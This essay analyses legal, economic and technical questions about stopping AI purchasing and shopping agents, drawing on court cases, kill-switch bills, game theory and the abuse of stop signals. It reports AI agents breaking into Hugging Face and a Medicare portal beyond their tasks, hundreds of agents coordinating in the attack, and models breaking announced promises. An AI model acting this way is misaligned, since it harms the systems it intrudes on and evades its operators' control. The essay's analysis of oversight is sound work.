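The most important court case so far about a shop excluding a customer's agent is Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law.

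In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, whether or not the customers had.

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant's design decided the case. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court reasoned that the user accessed Amazon, because the assistant is a tool, not a person. The court also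 worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals for using an AI browser.

The decision is narrow. The court wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Cooley notes that the outcome might change if the AI company exercised more control over the agent or its servers contacted the website directly. A rented purchasing agent usually runs on its operator's servers and contacts the supplier from there, so it resembles the case the court left open more than the one it decided.

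The court also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon has since relied on them. The appeals court refused to rehear the case on 10 September, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026). Ten days later Amazon blocked Muse, a new Meta agent that shops through its own browser. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) reports that Meta had declined a request to withdraw Muse from the site. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes both the block and the complaint as resting on contract law.

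A firm dealing with a rented agent may find that its terms of service bind the agent's user but not the company that provides the agent. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that Amazon's terms bind the shopper who accepted them, not Meta, although all of Amazon's complaints are about Meta. Amazon also uses its robots.txt file to ask 99 named programs to stay off its entire site. It can't list Muse, which has no published name, and the file couldn't enforce the request anyway.

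In the purchase, the supplier's terms likewise bind the buyer but not the software company that operates the buyer's agent. The supplier can either require the buyer to pass the stopping rules on to that company or sign its own agreement with the company.

A contract claim can still be effective. Ropes & Gray cite the earlier dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban against hiQ.

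At a hearing on 20 November 2026, the judge in Amazon's case indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has finally decided whether Amazon may exclude a customer's agent, though Amazon already does so by blocking Muse.

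### Stop duties in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires the provider of a high-risk system, the firm that develops it and puts it on the market, to design it for human oversight. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the firms that use such a system in their work. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend that use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the responsible authority without undue delay.

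The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that orders metal parts is probably not high-risk, so neither article would cover the purchase.

Even for a high-risk system, neither article extends to the firm's trading partners. Article 14 gives the stop button only to the people who oversee the system. Article 26 doesn't require a deployer that suspends its agent to tell a supplier the agent has ordered from, so the supplier may keep cutting metal for an order that nobody is monitoring.

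### United States bills and California's order

Three bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 deal with stopping AI systems, and by early October none had become law.

The AI Kill Switch Act would grant the strongest powers. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced it in the House on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Loss of control is one of the emergencies that would allow such an order (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, USA Today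 reported that Senator John Kennedy planned a matching bill in the Senate.

A shutdown order could halt the purchase if the firms' agents ran on the affected model. But the order would go to the model's developer, and neither the supplier nor the carrier could request a shutdown order over nine duplicate orders, because these fall far short of a catastrophe.

Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The bill aims to let businesses and federal agencies see and stop dangerous agents inside their own networks, including agents that arrive in third-party software or through a vendor. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology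 (NIST) to publish standards, guidelines and best practices. The bill comes closer to covering the purchase, because the supplier could learn to recognise and refuse a faulty visiting agent, though it would still be stopping the agent only in its own network.

The AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill, proposes an "emergency button" to make shutting down an AI system easier, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track it, ITPro reports, and Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later. As described, both bills concern control over an AI system, not a transaction between two firms. ITPro expected it could take months for the president to sign any bill on the subject.

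California has not imposed a shutdown duty either. According to Gulf News, Governor Gavin Newsom's 2026 executive order requests expert recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and on independent checks of whether the shutoffs work. Such checks could help a supplier decide whether to trust an operator's promise to stop, but the order gives the supplier no right to demand that the operator stop.

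The US government can already interrupt access to a model through export controls. In June 2026, according to Roll Call, Commerce Department controls temporarily blocked access to new models from Anthropic. A firm whose agents depended on those models would have had to stop, even if it had done nothing wrong.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the injured firm and the operator didn't know about each other's involvement.

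- **11 to 13 July:** the agents attack Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses this, two days before the introduction of the AI Kill Switch Act.
- **26 August:** OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publish reports on the incident.

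OpenAI was the operator, the model provider and the principal, so it had every technical means of stopping the agents. However, for a week after the attack it had not identified them as the source. Hugging Face knew about the attack days earlier but could not end the agents' processes. It could act only on its own systems, for example by closing connections and withdrawing credentials.

A legal right to demand a stop would not have helped Hugging Face much, because it did not know whom to send the demand to. Agent identifiers tied to a legal owner could have shown whom to contact, provided the agents could not operate without them. Even if the AI Kill Switch Act had been law, Homeland Security could not have used it in time, because the department could not have ordered OpenAI to shut anything down before someone had linked the attack to OpenAI. *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill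 Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization Review, 2026) gives the date of the bill's draft as 13 July, which was the last day of the attack.

The number of agents would also have made the attack harder to stop. METR's investigation, as summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. A stop signal sent to one agent would have left the others running. Hugging Face could not have known how many there were, so only a signal covering everything the operator ran in that test would have had the right scope.

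OpenAI describes the agents as research systems with reduced safeguards, and Hugging Face had not agreed to deal with them. The four firms in the purchase have contracts and addresses for each other, so they should be able to find the responsible operator much faster. But the carrier would have the same difficulty finding the operator if it received faulty bookings from a haulier's subcontractor it didn't know.

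### Operator, counterparty, neutral body or state

Those who would leave the decision to operators argue mainly that operators can act faster and know more. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that a kill switch has to work quickly and on good evidence, and that both are harder for government staff than for the operator. In IT Brew, Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security advises firms to control their own agents and keep other firms' agents from abusing their systems. But the operator in the Hugging Face case acted a week late, and Vermeer adds that an operator that isn't liable for failing to stop an agent may have no good reason to stop it.

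Amazon wants the counterparty, in this case the website owner, to decide which agents may enter. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its August ruling because it weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which usually need a restaurant's agreement before they take orders for it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the ruling, arguing that users, not Perplexity, operate the assistant. The Ninth Circuit feared that a ban would "impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

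In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that ordinary users may unknowingly break contracts if every website can ban agents in its terms, but that an owner's clearly stated refusal would have no legal force if none can. He expects owners to claim broader rights than they need to protect themselves. Amazon, for instance, has its own shopping agent and earned more than $68 billion in 2025 from advertising, which depends on people browsing its pages, according to The Paypers.

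Goldman's worry about ordinary users applies less to the purchase, because the buyer and the supplier can negotiate their terms. The supplier seems to have the right to refuse new orders from any agent, but that right alone doesn't entitle it to abandon an order it has already accepted.

A neutral body would have less to gain from halting an interaction than the firms involved. Tomašev and colleagues would give the power to halt to authorised overseers of a controlled market. In a factory, the integrator is hired by a client and knows every machine it covers. But overseers of open trade would need to see competing firms' orders, and those firms would have to agree on who appoints and pays the overseers.

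Lieu argues that the state should have several levels of intervention. He objects that governments can now only do nothing or order a shutdown felt around the world. Under his bill, the state would restrict a model first and shut it down only as a last resort. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that a shutdown switch used too aggressively or without clear standards could itself cause disruption and economic harm. A state order makes sense for a dangerous model that thousands of firms use, but it is far too blunt for a dispute over metal parts.

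The right should therefore depend on what someone wants to halt. Each firm can refuse new work on its own. Only the operator should shut down its agent, except in an emergency serious enough for the state to order it. For open orders, the most useful addition would be a short pause that any of the four firms may call. It could be modeled on OpenAI's rule for its most severe internal alerts, under which, according to Gulf News, the company pauses the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

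In the case of the repeated orders, the carrier's dispatcher would call a pause at minute 16, after the fifth booking, and send the reason to a named person at the buyer. All five orders would go on hold before the first reached the saw at minute 30, and they would stay on hold if the buyer did not answer within half an hour. If the buyer confirmed all five within that time, the first would reach the saw at most 16 minutes late. The contract could make the carrier pay for that delay only if the carrier had no reasonable ground for the pause.

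## Whether operators have an incentive to use a stop signal

A contract can give the carrier's dispatcher the right to pause the buyer's repeated orders at minute 16, but the right alone gives the carrier little reason to act. A pause takes up the carrier's staff time and may anger a customer, while the metal it would save belongs to someone else. The carrier can even gain by waiting, because it collects 360 euros for each truck the supplier cancels after the free hour.

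### What stopping costs and who benefits

An operator that stops its agents loses trade while they are stopped, and may face breach-of-contract claims over orders it has already accepted. A signed stop signal that gives a reason also comes close to an admission of fault. US federal courts don't accept safety measures taken after a harm as proof of negligence, but customers and insurers can still infer fault from the signal. Rivals with the same fault may also gain the operator's customers if they keep trading.

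Much of the harm that a stop prevents would have fallen on parties other than the operator. Suppose the software company that operates the buyer's agent rents the same agent to 200 manufacturers. An update makes the agent repeat orders at 10 of them, and each of the 10 will lose 12,000 euros unless the company stops its agent. A two-hour stop costs the company 100 euros in refunds for each agent it halts. Its contracts cap its liability at 1,000 euros per customer.

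| The company stops | Cost to the company | Saving for the company | Saving for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 agents | 20,000 euros | 10,000 euros | 120,000 euros |
| The 10 faulty agents | 1,000 euros | 10,000 euros | 120,000 euros |

A company that considered only its own finances would refuse to stop all 200 agents but would willingly stop the 10 faulty ones. Limiting a stop to the faulty agents therefore makes the company more likely to use it, as well as making it less disruptive. However, the company may need hours to identify those agents.

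A stop function can also win customers. In ITPro, Gary Barlet of Illumio argues that clear safeguards make organisations more willing to invest in AI, and Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects a mandatory kill switch to replace vendors' assurances with controls that customers can verify. Both work for companies that sell security products. Even if they are right, a firm gets this benefit from having a stop function, whether or not it uses it.

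### When one firm can stop the fault for everyone

Suppose several suppliers accept orders from the same faulty agent, and the identity company will suspend the agent's credential as soon as one of them reports it. The supplier that reports pays for the investigation and risks a dispute with the customer, while the others benefit for free. Diekmann (1985) described this kind of game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*.

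Let *n* be the number of firms. Each gains *v* if at least one firm reports, and a firm that reports pays *c*, which is smaller than *v*. If every other firm stays silent with probability *q*, a firm can expect:

*from reporting: v − c*

*from staying silent: v × (1 − qⁿ⁻¹)*

The second line holds because a silent firm loses *v* only if all *n − 1* others are silent too. If all firms behave alike and sometimes report and sometimes don't, the two amounts must be equal, since otherwise every firm would choose the better option. This gives *qⁿ⁻¹ = c/v*, so that:

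*q = (c/v)^(1/(n−1))*

*probability that nobody reports = qⁿ = (c/v)^(n/(n−1))*

If reporting costs 500 euros and each firm would lose 5,000 euros, *c/v* is 0.1.

| Firms | A given firm reports | Nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 54% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

The cost of reporting matters more than the number of firms. If that cost (*c*) is half of what each firm would lose if nobody reported (*v*), nobody reports in 46% of cases with 10 firms. Each firm's average payoff is only *v − c*, which it could also get by always reporting. In other equilibria, one particular firm always reports and the rest never do, but the firms need some way to settle which firm that is. Diekmann concludes that there is a definitive answer to what is rational only when players can communicate freely.

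In experiments with people, individuals volunteer less often in larger groups, but researchers typically don't find that larger groups fail more often, according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025). *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) notes that in some situations, bystanders who did not help said afterwards that they had not expected others to step in.

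The model also lets each firm decide only once. Real firms can wait to see whether another firm reports, so the usual failure is probably that a report comes late rather than never.

### When enough firms have to stop together

A firm cannot contain some faults by stopping alone. Suppose a false metal price spreads among the agents on four competing marketplaces. If only one marketplace halts trading, its customers move to the other three and the price keeps spreading. The marketplaces' choice resembles the stag hunt, also known as the assurance game, in which hunters must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

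*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) uses a version with four players that fits the marketplaces. Each earns 10 if all four halt. One that carries on earns 3 whatever the others do, and one that halts while any other carries on earns 0. If a marketplace believes that each of the others will halt with probability *p*, independently of the rest, halting pays when

*10 × p³ > 3*

which means that *p* must exceed 67%. The requirement is stricter in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), where 10 players earn 20 for a joint success, 12 for playing safe and 0 for a failed attempt. Each then needs to be more than 94% sure of every other player.

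The game has two stable outcomes, everyone halting and everyone carrying on, and which one occurs depends on what the players expect each other to do. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) explains, for two players, that a joint action is less risky to attempt when a wider range of beliefs about the other player makes it worthwhile. For the four marketplaces, only beliefs in the top third of the range justify halting, which makes it the riskier choice. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cites theoretical work in which small, persistent shocks push players towards the less risky outcome in the long run, so an agreement to halt together could decay if the marketplaces never practise it.

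A public signal can change the outcome without forcing anyone to obey. If each marketplace expects each of the others to follow the signal with probability 90%, halting is worth 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3, which is more than the 3 from carrying on. At 60%, halting is worth only about 2.2. All four must also know that the others received the signal. Four private warnings with the same content would be less effective, because no marketplace could tell whether it was about to halt alone.

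The volunteer's dilemma therefore describes faults with a bottleneck, such as a shared credential, and the assurance game describes faults that spread or divert. Neither applies when only one firm knows of the fault and the harm falls on others. That firm does not need to wait for anyone, but it may gain too little from acting to do so.

### Certificate issuers, internet routing and threat warnings

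Browser makers can stop a bad certificate issuer with little help from others, because few websites can survive if a major browser rejects their certificates. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and created false certificates for Google and other sites. DigiNotar noticed in July but did not tell the public. After a false certificate was discovered in late August, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company went bankrupt in September. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, and Mozilla followed about a month later.

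For browsers, this is the volunteer's dilemma with few players, and whoever acts loses little because most of the losses fall on the issuer and its customers. DigiNotar, the issuer, had the information first but also had the strongest reason to keep it quiet. The browsers' situation also slightly resembles the assurance game, because a browser that blocks pages its rivals still load may lose users. Google reduced this risk by leaving Entrust's existing certificates valid until they expired, which gave websites time to switch. In the purchase, payment providers and large marketplaces come closest to the browsers' position.

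Routing security is closer to the assurance game. Since about 2012, networks have been able to publish signed records of which network may announce which internet addresses, and to reject announcements that contradict them. These records did not cover half of the routes for the older and more common type of address until May 2024. Adoption was this slow even though the records are useful without every network taking part. A network that rejects false announcements protects its own customers immediately, and a large one, such as AT&T, which began doing so in 2019, protects many others. A 2017 standard called BGPsec verifies the whole path, but it needs support from every network on that path, and hardly anyone uses it.

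Only one firm needs to send a warning about an attack, so each may wait for another to do it, as in the volunteer's dilemma. A US law of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share technical details of attacks in the way it prescribes. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of such details shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% from 2020 to 2022, partly because a key participant stopped contributing. Legal protection reduces the risk of sending a warning but doesn't give the sender any benefit. Industry groups that share warnings only among members give firms a reason to join, though not necessarily to contribute.

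### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The portal went offline after 88 days.

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by the end of this period, after reviewing billions of agent runs |
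| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had not yet told the Australian government |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | Services Australia, which runs the portal, found the email, confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

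Neither model fits well, because OpenAI was apparently the only party that knew. A prompt warning would have brought OpenAI bad publicity, while it would have benefited Services Australia and the patients who rely on it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or kept its access, so the agent itself probably did little further damage during the 29 days. But a weakness remained open during that time, and someone else could have found it.

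A deadline alone would not have been enough. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for public tips, and nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. Officials then had their own reasons to keep the breach quiet. Information Age reports that the agency's security chief planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would not publicise it without mutual consent.

### How language-model agents play these games

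Agents may soon decide some of these cases themselves. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a game with six players. Each player starts with 40 units and can pay 0, 2 or 4 of them into a pool in each of 10 rounds. If the pool ends up with less than 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a set probability. The table shows how groups of identical models did, and how much each player paid when that probability was zero and paying had no benefit.

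| Model | Groups that reached 120 | Paid at zero risk | Paid at zero risk when told only its own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 20.9 units | 0.3 units |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 units | 1.4 units |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 0.0 units | 0.2 units |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 18.0 units | 4.8 units |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 37.4 units | 36.7 units |

Four of the five models paid about the same at every risk above zero, so they seem to have paid a fair share out of habit. An operator can't infer from this that its agent weighs the risk, and an instruction to maximise profit may change the agent's behaviour. One unreliable partner can also make a joint effort fail. Groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, mostly because Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round.

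*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) had copies of small open models play each other for 200 rounds in games that included the volunteer's dilemma and an assurance game. As the cost of volunteering rose from 12.5% to 87.5% of the benefit, the share of players that volunteered fell from 81% to 70% in the untuned models and from 46% to 34% in versions tuned on human preferences or rewards. In the one-round equilibrium for two players, it would fall from 87.5% to 12.5%. The models responded only weakly to cost, though this isn't a direct test of the formula because repeated play allows other equilibria. In the assurance game, the tuned versions joined the group project in 70% to 85% of decisions.

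Communication helps a great deal when players want the same thing. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a stag hunt. The models never cooperated without messages, but did so 96.7% of the time when each could first send a single word. Those models are now old, and announcements aren't binding. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models what they had publicly announced in six games, including the volunteer's dilemma, and then let them choose in private. On average, the models broke the announced promise in 56.6% of scenarios. The experimenters had written the announcements, though, and models might keep their own promises more often.

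*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing who takes responsibility. In the study, Claude models built software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of nine agents built the software than when one agent did. Agents in teams tested the whole system less often and were less likely to fix the harm they saw. Telling every agent that it was responsible for safety didn't reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part, helped much more, and worked best alongside a written safety specification.

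On a second task, Mythos Preview lost only 3 points. The agents also worked for one operator and shared a goal, so firms with opposing interests may behave differently. Experiments with humans are no substitute for tests with AI agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that none of 12 models cooperated at a rate within the human range in the prisoner's dilemma.

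### Automatic triggers and a neutral operator

If the four firms agree that three identical orders in an hour trigger a pause, no firm has to volunteer to stop, and each knows that the others will pause too. US stock exchanges have a similar rule. When the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, they normally all halt trading for 15 minutes, so no exchange can take the others' business by staying open. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

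Committing early may also make people more cooperative. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), participants chose one of five preset agents to play for them, and Huynh and colleagues report that people who delegate this way succeed more often.

A trigger may encourage people to act before it trips. China's new stock market circuit breaker tripped on two of its first four trading days in January 2016, and the regulator suspended it. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before the halt. A purchasing agent that knew the limit could likewise rush its orders through before reaching it. Outsiders could also set off a trigger on purpose.

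The firms could pay a neutral operator to decide whether to stop in cases that no rule foresees. This makes one party responsible instead of relying on many potential volunteers, as the safety lead did in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams. The firms should pay the operator a fixed fee and judge it on both missed faults and needless stops. If they paid it per stop, it would stop too often, and if it bore all the blame for false alarms, it would wait too long. The firms may watch less closely themselves once they have hired the operator.

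### Safe harbours, duties and insurance

A safe harbour protects a firm from claims if it stops a transaction in good faith. In the volunteer's dilemma, this protection lowers *c*, the cost to the firm that stops. If there are four firms and *c* is a tenth of *v*, the benefit to each firm when at least one stops, halving *c* cuts the chance that nobody acts from 4.6% to 1.8%.

US law already has a safe harbour for software that blocks harmful material. In 2009, the Ninth Circuit held that the security company Kaspersky was immune from a claim by Zango, whose adware it had blocked. In 2019, in a case against Malwarebytes, the same court refused to extend this immunity to blocking a rival's product for anticompetitive reasons. A safe harbour for stops would need the same limit. Because the halted firm would also bear the loss from an honest mistake, the safe harbour should probably cover only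 stops with a recorded reason, a narrow scope and a short expiry.

A duty to stop or notify, backed by a penalty, instead raises *v*, the amount a firm loses through inaction. Doubling *v* has the same effect in the formula as halving the cost. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* likewise finds that greater damage from failure makes success more likely. The EU's NIS2 directive gives operators of important services 24 hours to send an early warning about a significant incident. But it mainly covers incidents affecting the firm's own services, while OpenAI's agent had broken into someone else's.

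The main objection to such duties is that they can discourage firms from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records. If the deadline starts when a firm learns of an incident, a firm can avoid having to report by not searching. A law could reduce this problem by requiring regular searches and penalising late reports much more heavily than the incidents that firms find and report themselves.

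Insurers can require a working stop function without waiting for a law, by making cover depend on a successful test. They could also cover the cost of stopping. Marine policies have long included a "sue and labour" clause, under which the insurer repays reasonable spending to prevent an insured loss. If the software company's policy repaid its 20,000 euros of refunds, the company would have no financial reason to leave the 200 agents running. As with easy rollback, generous cover can make firms careless. An insurer also has little reason to prevent losses it doesn't cover, so the policy would have to include the operator's liability to others, but the company's 1,000-euro cap keeps that liability low.

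### Refusing agents that can't be stopped

The supplier could refuse orders from agents that lack a stop interface. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn others not to deal with agents that lack certain safeguards, just as browsers flag websites without a secure connection. A large marketplace could probably enforce such a rule alone. A small supplier would lose customers to less careful rivals, so it faces the same assurance game as before. The rule would also exclude small firms that can't afford certification, even if their agents are harmless.

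Suppliers could solve this by refusing together, but they would risk breaking competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union restrict agreements between competitors, and a good purpose is not always a defence. In 1941, the US Supreme Court ruled against dress manufacturers that had jointly refused to supply shops selling copied designs, even though they argued that copying was wrong. In 1961, it allowed a heater manufacturer to sue over gas companies' refusal to supply gas for burners without their trade association's seal of approval. The manufacturer claimed that the association's tests were arbitrary and influenced by competitors. A seal for agents that can be stopped would be open to the same complaint.

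Sharing technical facts carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because it is very different from sharing prices or business plans. Five carriers could therefore tell each other that an agent repeats its bookings, and each could decide for itself whether to refuse the agent. They should not agree that all five will refuse it, or tell each other what they charge.

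This advice is hard to follow in an assurance game, because a halt that needs several rivals works best when each knows what the others will do. The stock exchanges avoid the conflict because the securities regulator approves their common rule. Rival marketplaces could ask for similar approval of a published rule that sets the same trigger for every agent, ends the halt after a fixed time and gives the excluded firm a quick appeal. The buyer, supplier, carrier and payment provider face less risk when they agree on a pause, since they don't compete with each other.

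## Abuse of stop, cancellation and revocation signals

If the four firms agree to pause whenever one of them asks, a competitor of the buyer gains a new way to harm it. A message that is almost free to send could pause all the buyer's orders for two hours and cost the buyer perhaps 1,000 euros. The harm grows with the number of firms that obey. Emergency signals are especially tempting to abuse because their designers leave out checks that would slow them down.

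| Abuse | Example in the purchase | Why it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Forged or replayed signal | Someone sends a stop in the carrier's name, or resends a real one from last month | The receiver doesn't check who sent the signal or whether it is new |
| Genuine signal in bad faith | The carrier pauses an order to escape an unprofitable trip | The carrier has the right to pause and nobody checks its reason |
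| Flood of requests | Sixty false alarms arrive just before a real one | The supplier's staff can review only a few at a time |
| Provoked circuit breaker | A rival sends faulty orders in the buyer's name until the supplier's breaker cuts the buyer off | The breaker counts failures without knowing who caused them |
| Misused rollback | The buyer falsely claims that the supplier manipulated its agent, because the price has since fallen | The buyer gains from undoing a valid deal |

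A replayed signal carries a valid signature because it is an exact copy of a real one. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* points out that encrypting the connection doesn't prevent replay, and recommends single-use identifiers with a short expiry so that the receiver refuses a message it has already seen. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes the same attack on approvals, in which an attacker resubmits a legitimate authorisation from an earlier interaction. Replaying an old permission to resume can therefore be as dangerous as replaying an old stop signal.

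### Forged disconnections on the internet and Wi-Fi

TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, has a reset message that ends a connection immediately. Receivers used to accept a reset if it had the right addresses and a sequence number within a certain range, called the window. According to the standard's abstract, reproduced by GlobalSpec, long-lasting connections often have predictable addresses, so an outsider only had to guess a number in the window to end one. A typical window covered about 65,000 of the 4.3 billion possible numbers.

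*Improving TCP's Robustness to Blind In-Window Attacks* (Ramaiah, Stewart and Dalal, 2010) tightened the rule so that a reset must carry the exact sequence number the receiver expects. If the number is in the window but not exact, the receiver sends a challenge, and a genuine sender can repeat the reset with the correct number. This delays some genuine resets by one round trip, usually a fraction of a second.

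The Linux version limited these challenges to 100 a second by default. All connections shared the limit, and in 2016 researchers at the University of California, Riverside, showed that an outsider could use the shared limit to find out whether two computers were connected and then break the connection. Linux's developers raised the limit and made it vary randomly. Firms that limit stop signals should therefore give each sender a separate allowance.

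Requiring a TCP reset to carry the exact sequence number does not protect a connection from someone who can read its traffic. In 2007, the internet provider Comcast was found to be sending forged resets to interrupt customers' file sharing. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered it to stop in 2008, and Comcast switched to another way of managing congestion. A court overturned the order in 2010. The technical remedy is to authenticate the message cryptographically, as the newer protocol QUIC does when it closes a connection.

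Wi-Fi had a similar weakness. An access point disconnects a device by sending a "deauthentication" message, which originally carried no proof of who sent it. In 2014, the hotel company Marriott agreed to pay $600,000 after the FCC found that staff at a Nashville hotel had used a feature of its Wi-Fi monitoring system to disconnect guests' personal hotspots, while the hotel charged up to $1,000 per device for its own Wi-Fi.

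Protected management frames, added to the Wi-Fi standard in 2009, let devices reject disconnect messages that aren't authenticated with a shared key, though they can't prevent radio jamming. They remained optional on most equipment until the WPA3 security standard made them mandatory in 2018. That delay is a good argument for requiring signed stop signals between agents from the start.

### Certificate revocations and takedown notices

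Authentication doesn't prevent abuse when the sender has the power to stop something. In February 2018, Trustico, a reseller of web certificates, asked the issuer DigiCert to revoke about 50,000 of its customers' certificates, saying that they were compromised. DigiCert asked for evidence. Trustico's chief executive then emailed DigiCert the private keys for about 23,000 of the certificates, which obliged DigiCert to revoke those certificates within 24 hours. The two companies publicly disputed whether the revocation had been necessary.

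The demand for proof kept Trustico from having certificates revoked en masse on its word alone, but Trustico could meet it by exposing private keys that it should not have kept. ACME, the 2019 standard for automated certificate management, builds this check into the revocation request by requiring the sender to sign it with the certificate's own private key or an authorised account's key. A reseller that holds its customers' private keys could still sign such a request.

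Even a justified revocation can cause a dispute. In July 2024, DigiCert found an error in how it had checked who controlled certain domains and gave customers 24 hours to replace more than 83,000 certificates. One customer, Alegeus, obtained a temporary court order to stop DigiCert from revoking its certificates, and DigiCert gave some customers a few more days. A later extension to ACME lets a website's software check whether to replace a certificate early, which makes a sudden revocation less disruptive.

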